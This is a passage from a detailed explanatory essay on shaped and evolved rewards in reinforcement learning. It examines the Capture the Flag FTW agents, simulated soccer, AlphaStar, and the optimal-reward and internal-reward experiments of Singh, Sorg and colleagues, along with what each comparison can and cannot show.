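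Each agent's network learns during matches, using the agent's own table to compute the reward. It updates each time 32 of the 100-step pieces arrive from the agent's matches, or about every three and a half minutes of play.

### How a table spreads

From time to time, the system compares an agent with another one from the population. It uses their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. If the estimate shows a big enough gap between them, the system replaces the weaker agent's network, reward table and settings with copies of the stronger agent's. It then makes small random changes to the copied table and settings, but not to the network.

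It is unclear how much better one agent must be before another copies it. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the losing agent copies the better one if an agent's estimated win probability is "less than 70%". Read literally, this would trigger copying between two almost equally skilled agents, since each would have a win probability near 50%. The sentence is probably a slip, as it would make more sense for 70% to be the win probability that the stronger agent needs. The calculations below assume that an agent copies another when the other's estimated chance of winning is at least 70%.

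Each team has two copies of one agent, so the team ratings differ by twice as much as the agents' ratings. The formula equals 0.7 when the team ratings differ by 147 points, or about 74 points per player.

Suppose agent A has a rating of 1,200 and agent B has 1,110. A team of two As is then rated 180 points above a team of two Bs and should win about 74 per cent of the time, so B copies A. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen to three of the weights.

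| Event | A's weight | B's weight before | B's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the flag | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

Each weight B inherits has a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. In this example, only the penalty for conceding a capture has changed. If each weight changes independently, the chance that all 13 stay the same is 0.95 to the power 13, or 51 per cent, so about half of all copies start with exactly the same table as the original.

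Most of the training settings change in the same way. One exception is the number of steps between updates to the slow part of the FTW agent's network, which also has a fast part that updates on every step. This number gets a new random value, from 5 up to about 20, instead of a 20 per cent change.

After copying A, B plays at least 1,000 matches before its table or settings can change again, enough for about 1,400 updates to its network. The network started out identical to A's but now trains with a larger penalty for conceding. If the larger penalty helps, B's rating should rise above A's. If B gets far enough ahead, A or another agent will eventually copy B, and the new penalty will spread.

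A single change is unlikely to raise B's win rate against A to 70 per cent. If the new penalty makes each player better by 10 rating points, two copies of B would beat two copies of A only about 53 per cent of the time. B would need other improvements, probably mostly in its network, before agents started copying it. The system selects whole agents, so an agent's network, table and settings spread together. Whether a weight in the table spreads can therefore depend on the quality of the agent's network, which means that harmless or slightly harmful weights can spread and helpful ones can disappear.

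In biological evolution, parents pass on their genes but not the skills they have learned, whereas an FTW agent inherits both. Copying the network saves a lot of training, because agents don't have to relearn basic skills such as walking down a corridor. But it also means that a new reward table is only ever used to improve a network already trained with earlier tables.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* describes the method as "inherently greedy", and Jaderberg and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. A table survives if its agent is doing well now, or at least soon after the 1,000 matches end. For example, a beginner whose table changes to give a much larger penalty for conceding captures might spend its first 20,000 matches guarding its own flag and scoring very little, and only then learn to combine defence with attack. Even if it would have become the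 strongest agent in the population, it would probably have copied another agent long before that.

The researchers also mention that keeping a population diverse is difficult. Each copy deletes one table and duplicates another. After many rounds, most of the 30 agents may descend from a few of the original ones and so have nearly the same table. The 2019 announcement of the work by Jaderberg and colleagues includes a family tree of the population that shows which agents copied which.

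### How the weights moved

Jaderberg and colleagues chart three of the 13 weights during training. The agents' weight on picking up the opposing flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The chart shows only how large the weights are relative to one another.

This pattern has a natural explanation. An agent has to pick up the flag before it can capture it, and a beginner rarely captures one by accident. A large reward for the pick-up gives it something to learn from. Once the agent can reach the flag reliably, the same reward is less useful, and may do harm by keeping it in the other team's base when it should be defending its own. By then its opponents have also become good at capturing flags, so stopping them matters more.

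The order in which the agents learned about the game fits this account fairly well. The researchers used a simple statistical model to test how much information about the game they could recover from the network's internal activity. Information about the two bases and picking up the flag appeared before information about tagging or the teammate's situation.

The agents' behaviour also changed. The researchers automatically sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear became common early in training, as one would expect from agents with a large reward for picking it up. Following a teammate became very common in the middle of training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base increased again towards the end, which Jaderberg and colleagues connect with the larger penalty for conceding.

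It is harder to tell whether the weights moved because the changes helped agents win. Each change is 20 per cent, so doubling a weight takes four increases (1.2 to the power 4 is 2.07), and roughly halving it takes three decreases. Each time an agent is copied, a particular weight has a 2.5 per cent chance of going up. Training lasted about 450,000 matches, and agents wait 1,000 matches between rounds of copying, so each agent goes through at most about 450 rounds. That allows about 22 changes to each weight, which is enough to double it but not to search very thoroughly.

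A weight could also double by luck. If an agent's ancestry included all 450 rounds and the weights made no difference to who won, a rough calculation suggests that each weight would still have about a 12 per cent chance of at least doubling. In a table of 13 weights, one or two would be expected to do so. Over 100 rounds, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Averaging over the 30 agents doesn't remove this problem, because agents with a recent common ancestor share its lucky changes.

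These three weights may therefore have changed by chance, although the match between the penalty for conceding and the increase in defence suggests that the weights at least influenced how the agents played. One could test whether a change helped by training some populations with that weight held at its early value and seeing whether they ended up weaker.

The large early weight on picking up the flag is some evidence that each weight's starting value was drawn separately, although the plain reading of the formula is that each agent made a single draw for all of them. With a single draw, the weight on pick-ups would have started equal to the others and could only have become larger through 20 per cent steps. An agent could copy another at most about 50 times in the first 50,000 matches, which would change that weight two or three times on average. With separate draws, some agents would have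 started with a large reward for pick-ups, and these agents would probably have been the first to learn anything and the first that others copied. However, selection could also have produced the early lead from a few well-timed changes.

Whichever is right, the search produced a sequence of tables rather than a single best one. Each table was selected for improving agents that had already trained on the earlier ones. A new agent trained from the start on the final table would get a relatively small reward for picking up the flag early in training, when that reward would help most, so it might well learn more slowly than the original agents did.

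## Did evolved rewards do better than hand-designed ones?

In Capture the Flag, agents with evolved rewards did better than agents trained on the points that Quake III Arena awards. Those points were the game's default scoring system and nobody had adjusted them for training agents, so the result doesn't show whether evolved rewards would beat hand-designed rewards tuned for that purpose.

### Isolating the reward

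Jaderberg and colleagues trained five kinds of agent on indoor maps, and again on outdoor ones. One, the win-only agent, learned nothing. The table shows how the other four differed and how they did in fetch, a test based on Capture the Flag without opponents, where two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can on an unfamiliar indoor map.

| Agent | Trained with | Reward | Network | Flags per fetch match |
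|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake points | Copies of itself | Quake points | One speed | 9 |
| PBT with Quake points | A population | Quake points | One speed | 14 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | A population | Evolved table | One speed | 23 |
| Full FTW | A population | Evolved table | Fast and slow parts | 37 |

"Temporal hierarchy" is the researchers' name for the FTW network's combination of fast and slow parts.

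The PBT agent with Quake points and the FTW agent without temporal hierarchy differed only in their reward. They had the same network and the same way of choosing opponents, and PBT adjusted their other settings. Replacing Quake's points with evolved tables raised the score from 14 flags to 23.

The chart in the 2019 announcement by Jaderberg and colleagues instead compares the full FTW agent with a self-play agent rewarded with Quake points. The FTW agent overtook strong human players after about 180,000 matches and finished with an Elo rating of nearly 1,600, while the self-play agent levelled off below the strong humans. But the two agents differ in their training partners and network as well as their reward. In fetch, the population raised the score by 56 per cent, the evolved reward by 64 per cent and the network by 61 per cent. These proportions might have been different if the researchers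 had made the changes in another order, but the evolved reward accounted for only part of the improvement.

The fetch scores are averages over 10,000 matches, so luck within matches hardly affects them. Luck in training is a bigger concern, because the researchers seem to have trained only one population of each kind per map type. A second population with evolved rewards might have ended up with different tables and a different score.

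Fetch also has no opponents, so only four of the 13 events can happen: a pick-up or a capture, by the agent or by its teammate. The test can't show whether penalties for conceding captures made agents better defenders. It is a little surprising that the evolved reward helped so much here, since Quake's points already reward captures generously. The agents with evolved tables may simply have learned to navigate better, because more events in a match gave them a reward to learn from.

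Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents on fetch alone, with a hand-written reward of +1 for each pick-up and each capture. With the one-speed network, these agents scored 30. With the same network, the agents trained on Quake's points scored less than half as much, while the agents with evolved tables scored about three-quarters as much, even though they had not practised fetch.

### What else the evolved tables changed

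The comparison of 14 flags with 23 changes only the reward, but the two rewards differ in several ways. The evolved tables cover 13 events instead of six and include penalties, all chosen by people, so some of the improvement could have come from this broader list rather than from evolution.

The broader list also gave the network more information, because the latest reward is one of its inputs. Under Quake's points, this input stays at zero when the opponents pick up or capture the flag, but under an evolved table it changes immediately. The agent could also get this information from the flag status on its screen, but it would first have to learn to read the display.

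To help train their networks, the agents also had a side task of predicting the next reward from three recent images. Half of the examples ended in a reward. Under Quake's points, only six kinds of event could produce those rewards, so the task did less to train the networks to recognize the other seven. A fixed table with weights for all 13 events would have provided the same benefit as evolved rewards.

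The overall size of the rewards probably doesn't explain the difference, because population-based training (PBT) could adjust the bonus for varied choices to match their size in both populations.

The caption to the paper's main results chart describes the Quake baseline as "hand tuned reward shaping", but the supplement lists the weights as the game's defaults, and nothing in it suggests that anyone tried other values.

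The next table lists five rewards that one could give to otherwise identical populations. Jaderberg and colleagues report results for only two of them.

| Reward | Events with a weight | Results reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Quake points, fixed | 6 | Yes |
| +1 for good events and −1 for bad ones, fixed | 13 | No |
| Weights carefully tuned by hand, fixed | 13 | No |
| Final evolved weights, fixed from the start | 13 | No |
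| Evolved weights, changing during training | 13 | Yes |

Testing the fixed table of +1s and −1s would show how much the agents gained from the researchers' choice of events and signs. Comparing evolved rewards with carefully hand-tuned ones would show whether evolution can beat a competent designer, which most people would want to know before using it.

Evolution may have helped by finding good weights or by changing the weights as the agents improved. Telling which would require training new agents from scratch on the final evolved weights. If these agents did as well as the originals, the benefit would have come from the weights themselves, which other researchers could simply copy. If they did much worse, it would have come from changing the weights during training.

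Variety is another possible benefit. Thirty agents with different tables may play differently, which would give each agent a wider range of opponents to learn from. One could test this by giving all 30 agents the same table and changing it for all of them at the same time.

A sensible fixed table with all 13 events might well have closed much of the gap. Even so, evolving the tables saved the researchers the work of finding one by hand, which is useful in a game where good weights are hard to guess.

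### Matches against people

The matches against people show how strong the complete system was, but they provide little evidence about the reward. They included FTW agents with and without the temporal hierarchy, but no agents trained on Quake's points. Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and mixed them at random with agents, as teammates and as opponents. The players did not know which kind of agent was in a match and could not talk to each other. Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per match than teams of two FTW agents. Slashdot's *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III* quotes The Verge's win probabilities: 74 per cent for teams of agents, 52 per cent for strong human players and 43 per cent for average ones.

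In a separate study, two professional games testers played as a team against two FTW agents and tried to find weaknesses. After six hours on one fixed, complicated map, they were winning consistently. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and talked during play to coordinate captures that avoided them. When the map changed every match, as it had in the agents' training, this method stopped working, and the testers won 25 per cent of matches and drew 6.3 per cent.

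The way the researchers trained the agents helps explain their predictable routes. Other agents rarely had a chance to study an agent's habits on a particular map, so these habits caused few losses, and selection did little to remove them.

Fast reactions helped the agents too. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and their tagging accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for humans. The researchers later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won only 21 per cent of matches against these agents, and the professional testers won 30 per cent.

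### Evolved rewards in simulated soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues applied the same approach to two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. Each player has a spherical body, two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can speed up, slow down, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

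The reward has four parts, which the researchers call channels. Two come from the match itself, a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding. The other two are shaping rewards, which the agent can earn at every step:

- the player's speed towards the ball, counted as zero when the player moves away from it
- the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal

The reward for running towards the ball has the same flaw as the one in the bicycle experiment, since it doesn't penalise running away. Because a goal ends the match, an agent with a large enough weight on this reward could get more total reward by never scoring. Liu and colleagues knew that their shaping rewards would produce bad behaviour if the weights were wrong, and relied on evolution to adjust the weights.

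Each channel has its own weight, α (alpha), and its own discount factor. The agent maximises the expected value of

α₁ × (discounted sum of channel 1) + α₂ × (discounted sum of channel 2) + …

The Capture the Flag agents used one fixed discount factor for every event. Separate factors let a soccer agent value goals far in the future while valuing running mainly for its immediate reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.999 for goals and 0.99 for running. The players act 20 times a second, so a goal ten seconds away is 200 steps away and keeps 82 per cent of its weight. A reward for running that is equally far in the future keeps 13 per cent.

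Liu and colleagues trained 32 agents and used Elo ratings to decide which ones should copy others. An agent could copy another if its expected win rate against that agent fell below 47 per cent, a gap of only about 21 rating points. It took the other agent's whole network, but for each setting, including each reward weight, it had a 50 per cent chance of taking the other agent's value and otherwise kept its own. This makes a poor weight less likely to spread just because it belongs to an agent with a good network. It also means that a network may suddenly have to learn from a mixture of rewards that neither agent used.

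### How the soccer rewards changed

Early in training, the agents ran straight at the ball and teammates crowded around it. The weight on running towards the ball then fell quickly relative to the weights on other rewards. Teammates began to spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became much more common. The evolved discount factors also diverged, so that the agents looked further and further ahead when valuing goals and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, but only a short way ahead when valuing running towards the ball.

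To check whether the players were cooperating, the researchers set up a situation where passing would help. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited to the left or the right. After 5 billion training steps, the agents completed 0 passes in 100 attempts with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56, although no channel rewarded passing.

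The penalty for conceding a goal shrank almost to zero at first, then grew again towards the end of training. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agents learned to score before they learned to defend.

The penalty for conceding also grew during training in Capture the Flag, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues repeated one soccer experiment three times, reasoning that a setting that mattered should evolve in much the same way each time. One of the learning rates and the bonus for varied choices evolved consistently. The researchers don't report the same consistency for the reward weights, so chance could still explain some of those changes.

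### What the soccer experiments compared

Liu and colleagues added one component at a time and measured each version's average goal difference against three reference teams. Agents with shaping rewards began beating a randomly acting opponent almost as soon as training started, while agents that received only the match rewards took longer. In a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, the team without shaping rewards came last.

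Giving each channel its own discount factor and value estimate sped up learning but did not clearly improve final performance. Agents with separate channels took 15 billion steps to reach an average lead of 0.2 goals, while similar agents without them took 35 billion. The agents without separate channels eventually did better against the reference teams, but a team with separate channels won the tournament.

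None of these experiments compares evolved weights with fixed ones. Every population that received shaping rewards also evolved their weights, so the results show that shaping helped, but not whether evolving the weights did. A population with the same four channels and sensible fixed weights would have allowed that comparison.

Matches between the reference teams also showed a problem with using Elo ratings for selection. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. A single rating for each team cannot represent this cycle. In a tournament of ten teams, B had the highest rating and A was only fifth, although A did better than B in the matches between them. A reward table may therefore spread because it suits the opponents in the current population, but do worse against others.

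### What later game agents did

DeepMind's next major game project was AlphaStar, an agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army. The first version beat a leading professional player 5–0. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent in training had its own learning objective, which could include "internal motivations" such as building more of a particular unit. These objectives changed during training and were meant to keep the agents' strategies varied, whereas the tables in Capture the Flag were meant mainly to provide frequent rewards.

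The final version relied much more on the match result. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. The researchers also gave the main agents rewards for following strategies sampled from human matches. These rewards measured how closely the agent matched the human example in its order of construction and in the units and buildings it produced. Each type was switched on at random 25 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote these rewards by hand, and evolution did not adjust them.

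AlphaStar started from a much better position than the win-only agent in Capture the Flag. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded matches and already ranked above 84 per cent of them, so it could win some matches from the start. In a simplified test on one map, agents trained without human data reached an Elo rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used it in every way the researchers had devised.

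Vinyals and colleagues mention Capture the Flag's evolved rewards as a way to handle hard credit assignment. AlphaStar kept the method of training many agents against one another, but used human examples where the FTW agent had used an evolved table of rewards. This approach requires a large record of skilled human play.

*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) used the Capture the Flag training system to evolve a small neural network that computes each agent's reward. Mutations added or subtracted 0.1 from the network's weights, so a weight could change sign, which was impossible in the FTW agent's table. In *Sample Factory* (2020), Petrenko, Huang and colleagues trained agents for the shooting game Doom and let PBT change the reward weights according to who won. Their agent won 78 matches, lost 3 and drew 19 against an agent trained against the game's scripted opponents.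 Because the two agents had trained against different opponents, the result doesn't show what the evolved reward contributed.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) used PBT to adjust the shaping rewards of humanoid football players, then added more rewards to encourage teamwork. The players moved and controlled the ball about as well as before, but they sent it towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly and did worse overall. The researchers suspect that their population of 16 agents was too small to tune the additional reward weights. Evolution removes the need to choose each weight by hand, but every extra reward enlarges the search, and some of the rewards may conflict.

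*PolicyEvolve* (2025) also uses match results for selection, but it evolves game-playing programs directly, without a table of rewards for individual events. Language models write the programs, and a new one joins the pool of elite players if it wins 60 per cent of its matches against those already there.

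## Why can a reward that differs from the goal serve the goal better?

In the game experiments, agents often won more when they trained on a reward other than winning. This is a little odd, because an agent that pursues a different goal from its designer's would normally do worse by the designer's standard. The usual explanation is that real agents are limited. For example, they run out of time to learn or cannot see everything that matters, and a different reward can make up for some of these limits.

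### The best reward for a given agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of a reward as a search problem. The designer starts with an agent, including its learning algorithm, and a range of environments in which it should do well. A fitness function, F, gives each of the agent's lifetimes a score. In nature this would be reproductive success, and in Capture the Flag it could be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

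r* = the r in R that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here R is the set of reward functions the designer considers. The history h is everything the agent observes and does in one lifetime while learning from r in a randomly chosen environment. The agent tries to maximise only r, and the designer works out its fitness afterwards.

The obvious choice of reward is fitness itself, given as the agent earns it. If fitness is the number of meals, this fitness-based reward could be 1 for each meal and 0 otherwise. In their longer 2010 account, Singh and colleagues point out that r* can never lead to lower expected fitness than the fitness-based reward, because r* is the best reward in a set that contains both.

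The guarantee holds only if R contains the fitness-based reward and the search finds the best member of R. A designer who can test only some candidates can get most of the benefit by including the fitness-based reward in the tests and keeping whichever does best. Even then, the guarantee covers only average performance, so r* may do worse than the fitness-based reward in some environments.

The search in Capture the Flag didn't meet the first condition. It could not have found a reward for winning alone, because the FTW agent's table had no entry for winning the match and its weights could not reach zero. This mattered little in practice, since the agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

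### Opening boxes before there is food

The guarantee doesn't cover how much better r* will be, or what it will look like. Both papers explore this with the Boxes experiment, which takes place on a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Two of the four corners each contain a box. The boxes stay there for the agent's lifetime, but may be in different corners in another lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat.

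A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes. The agent therefore has to open a closed box and eat on the next step. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing on each step, which refills it with food. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step.

The agent learns Q-values, which start close to zero. Early meals are rare because an agent that chooses among its six actions at random has only a 1 in 36 chance of opening the closed box in front of it and then eating.

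Each candidate reward assigns a number to each of the seven possible combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 of these rewards under two conditions and averaged the results for each one over 200 lifetimes. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food anywhere for the first 10,000.

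The table shows the best reward in each condition, along with the best fitness-based reward, which depends only on whether the agent is satiated or hungry.

| Agent | Boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
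| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward gives a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, although this adds nothing to its fitness. In the step condition, opening a box only reduces the penalty for being hungry, from 0.05 to 0.01, but this also makes it worth doing.

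During the first half of the step condition, no agent can gain fitness. An agent with the fitness-based reward gets −0.01 on every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer opening boxes to anything else. An agent with the best reward spends this time running between the boxes and opening them. This resembles the bicycle agent's circling, but here the habit is useful because, when food appears, the agent already knows how to reach and open the boxes and starts eating regularly almost at once. The agent with the fitness-based reward still has to learn how to do this.

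The best reward also makes the agent use both boxes. An open box takes 10 steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent that goes back and forth gets more meals than one that waits. With the fitness-based reward, the agent mostly stays near one box until it closes. With some of the 54,000 rewards, agents kept both boxes open more often than with the best one, but they ate less because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box.

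The fitness-based rewards in the table are fairly strong baselines because the search tuned them too. Their small penalty for hunger encourages exploration, much like the constant in Müller and Kudenko's shaping method. A reward of zero for hunger did far worse.

### How exact does the reward have to be?

The 2009 paper also includes the food-and-water problem that Booth and colleagues later gave to 30 people. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so being thirsty as well as hungry lowered the reward by 0.04.

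Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too little. This helps explain why Booth and colleagues' participants found the problem hard.

A reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise did very poorly in these tests, but Booth and colleagues say it would have been enough in theirs. The two results are compatible because the agents differed in their learning algorithms and settings, and most of Booth and colleagues' participants worked on a smaller grid. In this framework, the best reward depends on both the agent and its range of environments, so a reward that is best in one case need not suit another.

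### Why shaping would not have been enough

Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same is of limited use to an agent that will never reach that policy. The effect of shaping also fades as the agent learns. In the step condition, the effect of a shaping bonus for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food.

A simple fitness-based reward would be sufficient if an agent could live long enough in an unchanging environment and its algorithm were sure to find the best policy eventually. But fitness is measured over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

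Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about human preferences. A person who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by caring only about having descendants. People don't understand the world that well, so evolution did better by making them also care about eating and sex.

This seems to conflict with the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that a reward should specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by intuition, but they found their own rewards through an extensive search that tested each candidate by the fitness it produced.

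### Planning ahead and hidden food

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) looks more closely at the agent's limitations. It distinguishes the designer's reward, which measures how well the agent does, from the agent's internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also separates the designer from the learning agent, and allows the designer to observe things the agent can't.

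One experiment uses a three-by-three grid with walls that turn its rows into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The agent learns how its actions change its situation, then plans by working out the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps, called its planning depth.

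Reaching a worm and eating it can take up to eight steps. An agent that plans only three steps ahead often finds no plan that gets it to a worm. Every action then looks equally worthless under the designer's reward, so the agent moves at random.

The internal reward adds a bonus for actions the agent hasn't taken recently:

internal reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

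Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago earns a bonus of 0.5b, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9b. The bonus makes the agent explore the corridors, which brings it close enough to a worm for its planning to guide it the rest of the way. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives the designer's reward.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best values of a and b at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the agent ignores its reward and acts at random, so no reward can help. At depths of 8 and above, the agent can always plan its way to the worm, and the designer's reward is already the best. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped considerably, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

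In a second experiment, the agent can plan ahead without limit but sees the worm only when they are on the same square. It also has no memory of where it has looked since its last meal. The researchers ran each version of the agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 runs.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
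| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent with the designer's reward does much worse than one that acts at random, because it predicts food where it has found food before and keeps returning to the same place. In the best internal reward, the weight on actions not taken recently is nearly seven times the weight on eating, which is enough to outweigh this false prediction. The agent still cannot predict where the worm is, but it searches systematically. The unbounded agent keeps track of where it has looked and plans accordingly, so it finds about 50% more worms than the agent with the best internal reward.

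The internal reward that helps an agent most depends on the agent's limitations. In a third experiment, the shortest route passes through a dark room where the agent can't tell two squares apart. With the designer's reward, the agent keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward penalises the agent for going where its predictions have been poor, so it takes the longer route and eats 0.0895 worms per step. The best possible agent that avoids the room eats 0.0903.

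This reward was more robust than the thirst penalty. Sorg and colleagues kept the weights they had found for the dark room and moved the agent to a different grid, where a fan blows it away from the food. With those weights, the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for weights tuned to the new grid and 0.0335 for the designer's reward. Rounding the weights made almost no difference. However, both grids contain a spot that the agent predicts badly and can walk around, so this is a fairly easy test of whether a reward works in a new environment.

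The researchers designed each of these grids to expose a particular weakness, and chose bonuses they expected to help with it. They also ran one test on a standard problem, in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. A bonus for height helped in every version except the one where the agent's representation of the arm's position was coarsest. The results show that internal rewards can make up for several kinds of limitation, but they don't show how often a designer will guess the right kind of bonus.

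### Do stronger agents need internal rewards?

Sorg and colleagues define six types of agent by their reward and by how freely the designer can choose everything else about them, such as their planning depth.

| Reward | Other settings fixed in advance | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

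"No limits" allows any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far, however much computation it takes. The paper's main claim is that E will do better than B in many environments. Finding the best feasible settings is usually too hard, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

The paper also conjectures that internal rewards become less useful as agents become less limited. The printed text says that E and F perform equally well, because unbounded agents can already maximise the designer's reward. But the unbounded agents are C and F, so "E" is almost certainly a mistake. Sorg's thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), reletters the agents and says that the two unbounded ones perform equally well, because the one with the designer's reward is already optimal. This follows more or less from the definitions, so it is hardly a conjecture.

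The effect on agents that are merely stronger than today's is less clear. In the planning experiment, the benefit of an internal reward was zero for the weakest and strongest agents and highest somewhere in between. Making a very weak agent stronger may therefore increase the benefit, because the agent becomes able to act on the reward.

Whether an agent is limited also depends on its environment. Planning eight steps ahead is enough on a grid of nine squares but would help little in Capture the Flag. If people give stronger agents harder tasks, the need for internal rewards may not shrink. AlphaStar is an ambiguous case. After learning from human matches, it could use an undiscounted reward for winning, but its designers still added rewards for following human strategies.

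Another of Sorg's experiments suggests that an agent with more time to learn may need a different reward. The agent can eat worms, which the designer values at 0.04 each, or carry a worm across the grid and use it to catch a fish, which is worth 1. Eating worms is easy, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward is positive for eating worms and strongly negative for eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. The agent could learn to fish in that time, but would have too little time left to make up for the meals it had missed. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward is positive for eating fish and negative for eating worms, which discourages the agent from eating its bait. With the designer's reward, even after Sorg had adjusted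 it to encourage the right amount of exploration, fishing became worthwhile only at about 40,000 steps.

An agent with the reward suited to short lifetimes would keep eating worms no matter how long it lived. In general, a reward that makes up for a weakness may become a handicap once the weakness is gone. One way to deal with this is to change the reward during training, as in Capture the Flag.

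The argument that unbounded agents don't need an internal reward also assumes that the designer's reward is right. If it is wrong, an agent with no limits would still pursue the wrong thing. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and illustrates how they can fail to specify them with a self-driving car that drives on the hard shoulder because nobody told it not to. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them.

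### Is the search worth its cost?

A comparison between an internal reward and the designer's reward is a little unfair if it leaves out the computation needed to find the internal one. In the constant condition of the Boxes experiment, testing each of 54,000 rewards for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps took at least 108 billion steps. This search found a better reward for an agent that lives for 10,000 steps. It could still be worthwhile if many agents use the reward, but a designer might do better to spend the computing time on the agent itself.

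The search for a reward could also end up solving most of the agent's problem for it. Sorg shows that a reward can encode a whole policy by giving 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for any other. An agent that looks one step ahead would then follow the policy exactly, and finding the best reward would be as hard as finding the best policy. He regards this flexibility as an advantage because it lets designers choose how much to leave to the agent. Results are more impressive when two or three numbers in the reward were enough to improve the agent a great deal.

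In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) counted the computing time spent searching for a better reward when they compared their agent with an ordinary one. Their agent divides its computing time between planning and improving its own reward, while the ordinary agent spends all of its time planning with the designer's reward. One of their search methods adjusts the reward by gradient ascent, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists alongside more recent ways of learning rewards.

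On a small grid with food at the ends of corridors, the agent that searched for a reward did better than the ordinary agent when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary agent did better, and at a planning depth of 11 it played perfectly. This largely fits the conjecture. However, the rewards in this test could include the distance to the food, a useful hint from the researchers that the ordinary agent didn't get. Later tests replaced the hint with a measure of how well the agent predicted its environment, and searching for a reward still helped when time was short.

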